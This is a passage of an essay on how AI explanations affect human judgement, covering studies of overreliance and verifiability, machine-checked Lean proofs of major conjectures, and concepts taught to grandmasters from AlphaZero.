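The first premise is false in both arguments for the same reason, and anyone who knows what a beet looks like can refute either one. With the list, they have to read "bacon" and look for it in the photograph, whereas with the similar plates they can compare the pictures.

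Suppose the network confidently reads a handwritten 4 with an almost closed top as a 9. The inductive explanation shows three nines from the training examples that look very much like the drawing. The argument is that the drawing resembles these three digits, that all three are nines, and that it is therefore probably a nine. Both premises are true, but the drawing also resembles some fours, which the participant never sees. As with John Jones's resistant strain, the missing fact would change the conclusion, but here the participant has nothing like the laboratory report to reveal it.

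The caption might do better here. If it describes "a closed loop on top of a line" (an invented example, similar to the real captions), a careful reader may notice that the loop isn't closed.

An example therefore exposes a mistake when the system has confused two things that the person can easily tell apart, such as beets and bacon, but hides it when the two look alike. The designs of the experiments made each outcome likely. Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI that misrecognised food in ways most people would not. Cau and colleagues used a real network's mistakes, and half of their digits had each been identified correctly by at most 40 per cent of people in a preliminary test. The food participants also judged 24 plates, which gave them a chance to learn how the AI went wrong, while the digit participants each saw only one drawing.

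### Share prices

In a third experiment, examples did worst. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), 184 people with little or no trading experience made 734 decisions about buying or selling shares. The AI predicted whether a share would be worth more in a week and displayed its confidence. It had been right about 71 per cent of the time in testing, but the researchers again chose cases so that it was wrong half the time. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct decision.

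When the AI was confident, people made the correct decision 43.0 per cent of the time with inductive explanations, 52.5 per cent with abductive ones and 50.5 per cent with deductive ones. When it was not confident, they did best with no explanation (52.4 per cent). Cau and colleagues recommend abductive or deductive explanations when the AI is confident, and no explanation when it is not.

These numbers are weak support for that claim, since tossing a coin would have given 50 per cent. The 734 decisions were spread over eight combinations of explanation and confidence, or about 92 each, so a gap of nine or ten points between two combinations can easily arise by chance. The significant result in the analysis was instead that moving from an unconfident to a confident AI affected people's performance more favourably with abductive or deductive explanations than with no explanation. Participants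 were about equally likely to accept right and wrong predictions, so there is little sign that any explanation helped them tell the two apart.

Cau and colleagues' explanation for the poor result with examples is still plausible. Each example was a past trading day, shown as a table row with a date, a price and five technical indicators. A novice who struggles to interpret one such row now has three more to interpret. The researchers think many people ignored the extra rows. They expect examples to work better with images, where people can see a similarity at a glance.

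### Were the deductive explanations deductions?

The labels suggest that these experiments compared deductions with weaker kinds of argument. What participants saw was this:

| | Inductive | Abductive | Deductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Four similar plates | (not tested) | A list of recognised ingredients |
| Digits | Three similar digits | A heat map over the drawing | A caption, such as "it is represented as a straight line" |
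| Reviews | Three similar reviews | The review with influential words highlighted | Influential words and their weights for good, average and bad |
| Share prices | Three similar trading days | Indicators shaded by their influence on the prediction | A rule with thresholds for the indicators |

The list of ingredients gives only the first premise of a deduction about the plate. It leaves out the general rule, which Hempel considered essential. One think-aloud participant said of the lists that "you can see what it's detecting but not why". Another supplied the rule herself, reasoning that nuts and dairy are high in fat, so the AI's answer made sense. Even with that rule, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a large salad with one slice of bacon may contain little fat.

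The digit captions have the same problem. One caption for a zero was that it has a round shape, but parts of a 6, an 8 and a 9 are round too. In the review experiment, the abductive and deductive explanations both came from LIME, a program that estimates how much each word matters by altering the text and measuring how the prediction changes. The two differed mainly in layout and in whether they covered all three verdicts or only the predicted one.

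The trading rules come closest to deductions, but only as explanations of the AI's output. If the rule is that the model predicts a rise whenever two indicators pass certain thresholds, and both have passed them, then the prediction follows as long as the rule has no exceptions, but the price may still not rise.

In all these studies, "deductive" means reasoning from something general to a particular case, and "inductive" means starting from particular cases. These uses of the words are reasonable, but the results can't show how people respond to a real deduction, because no participant received one about the question they had to answer.

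### The cost of checking

The form of the argument may matter less than how easily a person can check the answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Their main example is a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall.

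An AI that is usually wrong can still help a person who can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels images correctly 80 per cent of the time on her own. Her AI assistant is right only 10 per cent of the time, but she can always tell from its explanations whether it is right. She accepts its answer when it is right and otherwise relies on her own judgement, so her expected accuracy is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$, which is higher than she or the AI would achieve alone.

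Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments according to whether the explanations allowed verification. In all five cases where they did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three people performed just as well when given only recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were available, and it would have been easy to see more verifiability in the successes. Their table also has a single entry for food, apparently the experiment with the 24 plates, and doesn't separate lists from similar plates, so it can't explain the gap between 48 and 63 per cent.

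Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They varied the effort needed to check the AI's argument while keeping the argument the same. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended one and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze, while others read the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

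These explanations really were deductive. If a path leads from the start to an exit without crossing a wall, that exit can be reached. The results nevertheless depended on the size of the maze and the way the path was displayed:

- In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, a highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance compared with a bare recommendation. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares it reduced overreliance.
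- In the two larger sizes, people relied on wrong advice more when the path was in words than when it was highlighted. The written path was no better than no explanation.
- A bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze reduced overreliance compared with a bonus of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In a small exploratory test with 15 people, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice. But if a program can detect the illegal part of its path in order to colour it, it should withdraw the recommendation instead.

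Differences in the effort of checking fit the food results fairly well, since comparing photographs is easier than looking for each item on a list. They also fit the trading results, since three extra rows of indicators take a lot of effort to check and no explanation could let anyone verify next week's share price. Fok and Weld expect explanations to help little when the outcome depends on things that neither the person nor the AI can know.

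The digit results are harder to explain this way. The explanations for digits misled people most, even though looking at three small drawings takes only a few seconds. It is also unclear whether people skipped them. Participants given explanations took about twice as long as those without, although they also had at least one extra question to answer.

The account needs an addition, which is that a cheap check helps only if it tends to come out differently when the AI is wrong. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

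$$\frac{P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{looks sound})}{P(\text{AI wrong} \mid \text{looks sound})} = \frac{P(\text{AI right})}{P(\text{AI wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{looks sound} \mid \text{AI right})}{P(\text{looks sound} \mid \text{AI wrong})}$$

Suppose an AI is right 75 per cent of the time, so the odds that its advice is right are 3 to 1. If its explanations look sound in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and 30 per cent of those where it is wrong, a sound-looking explanation raises the odds to 9 to 1. An explanation with a visible fault lowers them to 3 to 7, so the person should reject the advice. But if explanations look sound 90 per cent of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, a sound-looking one leaves the odds at 3 to 1, however carefully the person inspects it. An explanation that shows three nines resembling an ambiguous 4 is probably close to this case. Such explanations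 may do harm, because people become more confident when their confidence should not change.

Fok and Weld describe another puzzle that suggests a remedy. A maze has three exits, and the question is which one has the shortest route. A path to the recommended exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the other routes are longer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. The equivalent for the digit would be to show the most similar fours beside the most similar nines. Cau and colleagues did not test this, but it would give people the comparison that was missing from the argument.

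Checking an explanation also doesn't always show whether the answer is right. In the food experiment, a faulty explanation was a good sign that the recommendation was wrong, but in practice an AI might mistake almond butter for peanut butter and still be right about the fat. Fok and Weld point out that a person who notices such a mistake may reject a correct answer, and that even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem herself and saves no time.

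### Argument form in experiments with language models

Few recent experiments with language models seem to vary the form of the argument. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking, uses explanations of the model's verdict and of its uncertainty, which differ in subject rather than form. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varies how persuasive the explanations are. The explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, without clearly improving accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent).

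The results were much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With explanations from a language model, they were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent when they saw only the model's answers. The model alone scored 60 per cent. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 47.5 per cent of the time with explanations and 27.5 per cent without.

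An LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. This fits the idea that checking is what matters, but Fok and Weld's own table lists written reasons for logical puzzles among the explanations that people cannot verify. Either that classification was too strict, or the newer explanations are easier to check. The participants also rated the language model's explanations as clearer than the experts' explanations, with which they had scored only 55.5 per cent. On this task, unlike the one with plates of food, people favoured the explanations that helped them most.

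## Mathematical proofs that computers accept and few people can follow

The highlighted maze paths in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues were deductions that participants could check by eye. A mathematical proof is also a deduction, but specialists may need months or years to check a new one. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs of famous conjectures along with versions that a computer could check, so mathematicians can now be sure of theorems whose proofs hardly anyone has followed.

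### Waves, needles and a proof in two versions

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that a wave can focus very sharply at one instant but can't stay that way, so its average focusing over a stretch of time is much weaker than at the worst instant. For example, when a ring-shaped ripple on a pond runs inwards, the water piles up into a spike at the centre, which disappears a moment later. The exact version of this claim, known as the local smoothing conjecture, specifies how much weaker the average focusing is.

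Several other conjectures follow from the local smoothing conjecture. The best known is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025.

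On 18 October 2026 a model at OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Chinese technology report *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (爱范儿, 2026) says the proof relies on a new auxiliary differential equation. The next day OpenAI had a second version in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and on 26 October it published both. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the new results.

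In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry. According to OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. By October, a computer could check a proof overnight, and the explanation came later.

Mathematicians were still absorbing a much larger release from 6 October, which covered 372 open problems. They were split between excitement and alarm, according to The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). The Proofs and Prompts blog post *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments. Tim Santens had thought of one result, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions of two seemingly unrelated problems.

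Some of the anger concerned OpenAI's conduct, not whether the proofs were correct. *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that 24 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had written a letter of objection in September. In November, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) still criticised a lack of transparency. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, pointed out that Hardy could have told Ramanujan the same thing.

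### What Lean checks

Checking a theorem in Lean involves three things:

1. A *formal statement* expresses the theorem in symbols that all have exact definitions.
2. A *proof term* is an expression that builds the conclusion out of axioms, assumptions and earlier theorems. A person or an AI system can supply it.
3. The *kernel*, a small program inside Lean, works out what the proof term proves and compares this with the formal statement. If the two match, it accepts the proof. Otherwise it refuses.

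A complete theorem can fit on one line:

```
theorem n_is_even (A B : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) : B := f a
```

For example, A could mean "n is a multiple of 4" and B could mean "n is even". The brackets introduce the two propositions and then the assumptions, which are a proof `a` of A and a proof `f` that A implies B. The conclusion, B, comes after the last single colon, and the proof term is `f a`. Lean treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks that `f` needs a proof of A and that `a` is one, so `f a` proves B. This matches the stated conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the proof term were just `a`, it would prove A instead of B, and the kernel would reject it.

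Long proofs consist of a great many steps like this one. When Anthropic used a swarm of AI agents to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the agents wrote some 13 million lines of code in 11 days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. It doesn't matter if they guessed wildly, because Lean rejects a wrong guess and the agents can try again. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how this checking also lets people split a large problem into pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them in confidence. Language models are much less dependable at checking ordinary mathematical prose. A feature in Nature reports that they miss many errors and detect some that don't exist.

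Quanta Magazine describes formal proofs as aiming to remove the role of expertise and persuasion. The auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment found conclusions more believable after a good justification, whether or not the extra belief was warranted. But a famous author or an elegant paragraph doesn't affect a kernel's check of whether `f a` proves B.

But the kernel also does not check whether a proof explains anything. It would accept a deduction of the flagpole's height from the length of its shadow as readily as a deduction of the shadow's length from the height. It would also accept the theorem above with an extra assumption that the proof never uses, one as irrelevant as the birth control pills in John Jones's explanation.

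### One wrong symbol

A proof that compiles in Lean can still mislead in three ways, and a person has to look for them. The author may have left a gap, which Lean marks with the word `sorry`. The author may have declared an extra axiom, in the worst case the theorem itself. Or the formal statement may not express what the author meant. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, on the blog of the Italian company noze, checked ten proofs that OpenAI had published in August for these problems. A search of the files settled the first two, since the main files contained no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI had also prepared the proofs for re-checking by an independent kernel. To check for the third problem, someone had to read the formal statements.

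Suppose that someone wants to state that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Here are two attempts:

```
∀ N, ∃ p > N, Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)
∀ N, ∃ p > N, Prime p → Prime (p + 2)
```

The first line means that beyond every number N there is a p such that p *and* p + 2 are both prime, which is the correct statement of the twin prime conjecture. The second means that beyond every N there is a p such that *if* p is prime, then so is p + 2. This has a one-line proof: take p = 2N + 4, which is even and greater than 2, so it is never prime. The "if" condition is then false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. For N = 10, this gives p = 24. The kernel would rightly accept the proof because the theorem is true, but the theorem has nothing to do with twin primes.

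If a Lean proof uses only the standard axioms and the kernel works correctly, the proof almost certainly has no false premise or faulty step. The remaining objection is that it proves something other than the intended theorem. A mathematician can check for this without reading the proof, but she has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. For twin primes, that means the definition of "prime", while for local smoothing it includes the definitions of a wave and of how sharply it focuses.

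Checking that formal statements match the original problems takes time, and it can lag far behind the proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42 per cent of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October came with complete Lean certificates, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

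The difference between a theorem and its description also mattered in September, when OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* later concluded that the published material narrowed the claim in the announcement. Both can be right, because the certificate covers the formal statement but not descriptions of it in a press call.

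Suppose, for illustration, that the kernel wrongly accepts one proof in a million and that one formal statement in fifty mistranslates the intended theorem. After certification, there is still about a 2 per cent chance that the intended theorem hasn't been proved, almost entirely because of mistranslation. A second kernel would barely reduce that risk, but a second expert reading the statement might reduce it a lot.

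### Tymoczko's Martians and Thurston's empty field

Philosophers first argued about such proofs after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists. A computer checked that each arrangement was impossible in such a map, a task far too long for anyone to do by hand.

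Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. A traditional proof is convincing, formalisable and *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look it over from beginning to end. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so the grounds for believing it were empirical evidence that the machine and its program had worked properly. Tymoczko imagined a genius called Simon among Martian mathematicians. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to justify some results with "Simon says", and the Martians come to accept this as a method of proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form and was more respectable only because there was good evidence that computers are reliable.

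Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people check whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. If they find another way to check, the concept of proof stays the same. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that the empirical element was new, since someone who relies on a long hand calculation also assumes that whoever did it made no mistakes.

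Lean strengthens these replies. Appel and Haken's program served one proof, and a bug in it might have gone unnoticed. Lean's kernel checks every theorem written in the language, so there are many more chances to notice a bug. An AI system that merely announced theorems would be in Simon's position, but OpenAI's model supplied a file that anyone with a suitable computer can check. Such checking gives better evidence that the proof is correct, but it doesn't make the proof any easier to survey.

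William Thurston, a Fields medallist, thought philosophers had misread mathematicians' unease about the four-colour theorem. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the controversy reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. He believed that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding and that theorems are valuable as a means to that.

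As a young man, Thurston proved so many results about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, that within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, though open questions remained. He thought his papers relied on ways of thinking that few readers shared, so readers could not use his results. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more effort explaining the background to others, and they went on to prove theorems of their own.

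Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, describes three stages of work on a proof: generating it, verifying it and digesting it. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* quotes him calling the last stage "subjective and human-paced". In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, reported in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao added that other mathematicians must be able to understand a proof. His article *Rotating needles in space* (2026) is an example of digestion. It explains the Kakeya conjecture and the work that led to Wang and Zahl's three-dimensional proof to non-specialists in 16 pages with 11 figures. It appeared more than a year after that proof and two months before OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in all dimensions.

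### Justifying every step

The logicians Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023) define understanding in *Providing personalized Explanations*, which Thurston did not do. They treat an explanation as a tree of formulas, with hypotheses at the top and a claim at the bottom. A person understands it if and only if they can justify every hypothesis and every step of deduction.

Take an explanation that goes from A to B and from B to C. Write $t_A$ for the person's justification of A, and $d_{A \to B}$ and $d_{B \to C}$ for their justifications of the two steps. Their justification of the claim C is then

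$$d_{B \to C} \cdot (d_{A \to B} \cdot t_A)$$

This term has the same structure as the Lean proof `f a`, which applies a step to a premise. A Lean term has to satisfy the kernel, whereas this one depends on what a particular person can justify. If they can't justify A, an unknown $x_A$ replaces the missing justification, giving $d_{B \to C} \cdot (d_{A \to B} \cdot x_A)$. If they can't justify a step, an unknown replaces everything up to that step. The person understands the explanation exactly when no unknowns remain. A mathematician and a schoolchild can therefore get different terms from the same proof.

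Luo and colleagues also allow for someone who has an independent reason to believe C, but having such a reason doesn't count as following the explanation. A mathematician who believes the local smoothing conjecture because Lean accepted the proof is in this position. Her justification is very good, but it doesn't come from following the steps of the proof.

The definition fits proofs better than medical advice. In this logic, anything a person can fully justify is true and the person believes it, so nobody can understand an explanation and reject it. Jones's physician did both with the explanation for prescribing penicillin, but on Luo and colleagues' account she didn't understand it, because she couldn't justify the step to the recommendation. For everyday explanations, we need to distinguish following a step from endorsing it. In a proof the two nearly coincide, because someone who has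 justified every premise and step has no grounds for refusing the conclusion.

Even for proofs, whether a reader counts as understanding the explanation depends on how much it spells out. If a proof cites a hard lemma as a hypothesis, she could justify the lemma by saying that Lean accepted it, and she would count as understanding the whole proof. She might not if the proof also included the lemma's derivation. Mathematicians routinely leave out derivations in this way by citing theorems they have never checked.

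Thurston would probably also have thought the definition too generous. Each step in the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem is simple enough for a machine to verify. Somebody who read one line a second, eight hours a day, would finish in about 15 months. If they justified every step, they would meet the definition, yet they might have no idea why the theorem is true. Sauer, by contrast, recognised the central idea of two solutions in the October release within a couple of days. That is a long way towards Thurston's kind of understanding, whether or not he had checked each line.

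### Authors on video

Conferences now have to decide whether authors must understand what they submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says it did so because AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee worries about the number and quality of papers, and about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions carry their authors' names, and the organisers post all of them publicly. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantive use, and every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the work.

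Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover the importance of the results, the main difficulties, and the key ideas and intuition behind the proofs. AI tools may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

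This last rule makes understanding a separate requirement, so a paper with a correct proof can fail because nobody explained it well. In the video, an author has to show Thurston's kind of understanding, because nobody can justify every step of a long proof in half an hour. The video is weak evidence even of that, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI system helped to organise. Viewers also can't question a recording, although unanswered questions were one of the committee's main worries.

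A stricter test would take a lot of time because there are so many papers. The two previous meetings received about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list shows 1,665 for STOC. At 25 minutes each, the videos would run for almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if one person watched each video.

Hiring committees have fewer people to judge and can question them directly. An interviewer can pick any step, ask why it holds, and then ask what the idea behind it was. The first question is close to what Luo and colleagues' definition requires.

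### Is a successful check enough?

The best argument that a computer's check is enough is the record of proofs that relied on human review. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages, and a formal verification settled the matter only in November 2026. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages. Mathematicians used it even though, as Quanta Magazine notes, no human had fully understood it. When the start-up Axiom Math put it into Lean, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable.

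So accepting a proof without understanding it is nothing new in mathematics. People who cite the classification defer to its authors and referees, and people who cite local smoothing in seven dimensions may defer to Lean, which is the better authority. By the previous section's standard, an explanation is useful to the extent that it looks different when the AI is wrong. Lean's kernel meets this standard extremely well, because it rejects proofs that contain errors. Relying on it is still deference, but that is no reason to withhold belief, as long as somebody competent has read the formal statement.

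Accepting that a proof is correct and understanding why it works usually go together, but they should be judged separately. A mathematician who has read only the formal statement and knows that the kernel accepted the proof can accept that the conclusion follows. She can't explain why it does, or tell which parts of the proof would survive a small change to the problem. The kernel's result is enough if she needs the Kakeya conjecture in five dimensions as a step in her own proof, but it is almost useless for adapting the new auxiliary equation to another kind of wave.

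In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is less concerned about correctness than about the practical loss when people don't understand the ideas. He expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they would do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI models too.

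There is a serious possibility that mathematics might keep advancing without human understanding, because models that can prove local smoothing may also be able to apply it. People would still have to decide whether each new formal statement means what they intended, and this gets harder as the definitions build on concepts that no person understands. When AI solved a century-old mathematical problem in November 2026, Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand the result. Mathematicians had at least had a century to become familiar with that problem, whereas a conjecture that an AI system both formulates and proves will be new to them.

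## Chess: explaining moves for which players have no words

At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played a single chess endgame, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, and good players thought they knew how. But when the program defended with the rook, International Masters could not beat it, even after many attempts. They lost patience with its moves, which nobody could explain to them.

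The program worked from a table of every position that can arise in this endgame, about 1.9 million of them according to ChessBase, and had no principles of play. Thompson built the table by working backwards from checkmate and giving each position a number that showed how far away mate was. To defend, the program looked up its legal moves and chose the one that put mate off longest.

Michie and Johnston (1984) tell the story in *The creative computer*, and Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera (2022) quote the passage at length in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*. Players normally keep the rook close to its king, which protects it, but the program would separate the two at moments that made no sense to its opponents. They wanted it to explain its strategy, but neither the program nor Thompson could, and the answer was always "It's in the table."

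People could still learn to beat it. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne failed to win within 50 moves. A player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* reports that Browne came back better prepared and won the rook on move 50.

### The human window

"It's in the table" is a faithful explanation, because the table determined the move. It also points to a valid deductive argument. If separating king and rook delays mate for 24 moves and every other move allows it within 19, then separating them must be the longest defence. But this argument is no use to a player who wants to know where the 24 comes from, because she would have to follow an enormous number of variations to find out.

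Michie traced the difficulty to the limits of the brain. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) recounts his idea of a *human window*, the range of descriptions that people can use given how much they can store and calculate. Thompson's table and the rules of chess both describe his endgame exactly, but both lie outside this window. The table needs hardly any calculation but far too much memory. Somebody who memorised one position a minute, eight hours a day, would need nearly 11 years to learn it. The rules fit on a few pages and in principle settle every entry in the table, but using them this way requires calculating dozens of moves ahead. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, analyses chess endgames in terms of this trade-off between calculation time and memory. A description that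 people can use has to lie in between, with a manageable number of patterns and a little calculation.

Michie thought opaque programs might benefit science, because an unexpected prediction that came true would force scientists to look for a new explanation. But he worried about opaque systems that run factories, transport or air defence. Michie and Johnston imagine two supervisors who have to step in if such a system malfunctions. The system does the industrial equivalent of separating its king and rook, and when the supervisors ask why, it keeps repeating the same answer. Michie and Johnston conclude that a socially responsible design must make a system's decisions "not only scrutable but refutable".

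Thompson's table shows why the second demand adds something. Anyone could inspect every entry in the table, so in one sense it was perfectly scrutable. But to refute a decision, a supervisor needs some idea of what a bad one would look like. A wrong entry would have produced a bizarre-looking move, but many of the correct moves also looked bizarre, so a supervisor couldn't have identified the error from how the move looked.

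Michie later set a harder target for machine learning. In his terms, a *strong* learning system communicates what it has learned in a form people can understand, which he assumed would be symbolic. An *ultra-strong* system also teaches people to perform better. A study of the chess program AlphaZero attempted to teach people what the program had learned without putting it in symbolic form.

### Ideas as directions in a network

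AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead. Players already have words for part of what it learned. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity, although it never saw a human game. Human concepts may match less well in the parts of a network that matter most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers.

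Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, with 16,384 numbers in each of the two layers the researchers searched. They represented a concept as a *direction*, a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

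They found and selected concepts in three steps:

1. **Compare plans.** AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for weights $v$ that score the preferred line at least as high at every step $t$, so that $v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$, where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the layer's numbers in the preferred and rejected lines. (For plans that *avoid* something, the inequality is reversed.) They also pushed as many weights as possible to zero.
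2. **Test whether the concept is teachable.** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished program's move in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. **Test whether it is new.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived.

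For example, if a layer had only three numbers, they might be (2, 5, 1) in AlphaZero's preferred line and (2, 1, 4) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would then give scores of 5 and 1, so they pick out something that the preferred line has more of, but we can't tell from the calculation what it is.

The novelty test also covers only the games people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents them. An idea that is hard to find in those games may still be known to grandmasters who rarely get to use it.

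### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, so this was an inductive explanation by example, like the similar plates of food.

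| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, waited for Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

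Players know about queen sacrifices and know that provoking a weakness can be useful, but the combination was surprising. One grandmaster called an idea from another puzzle for the same concept "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

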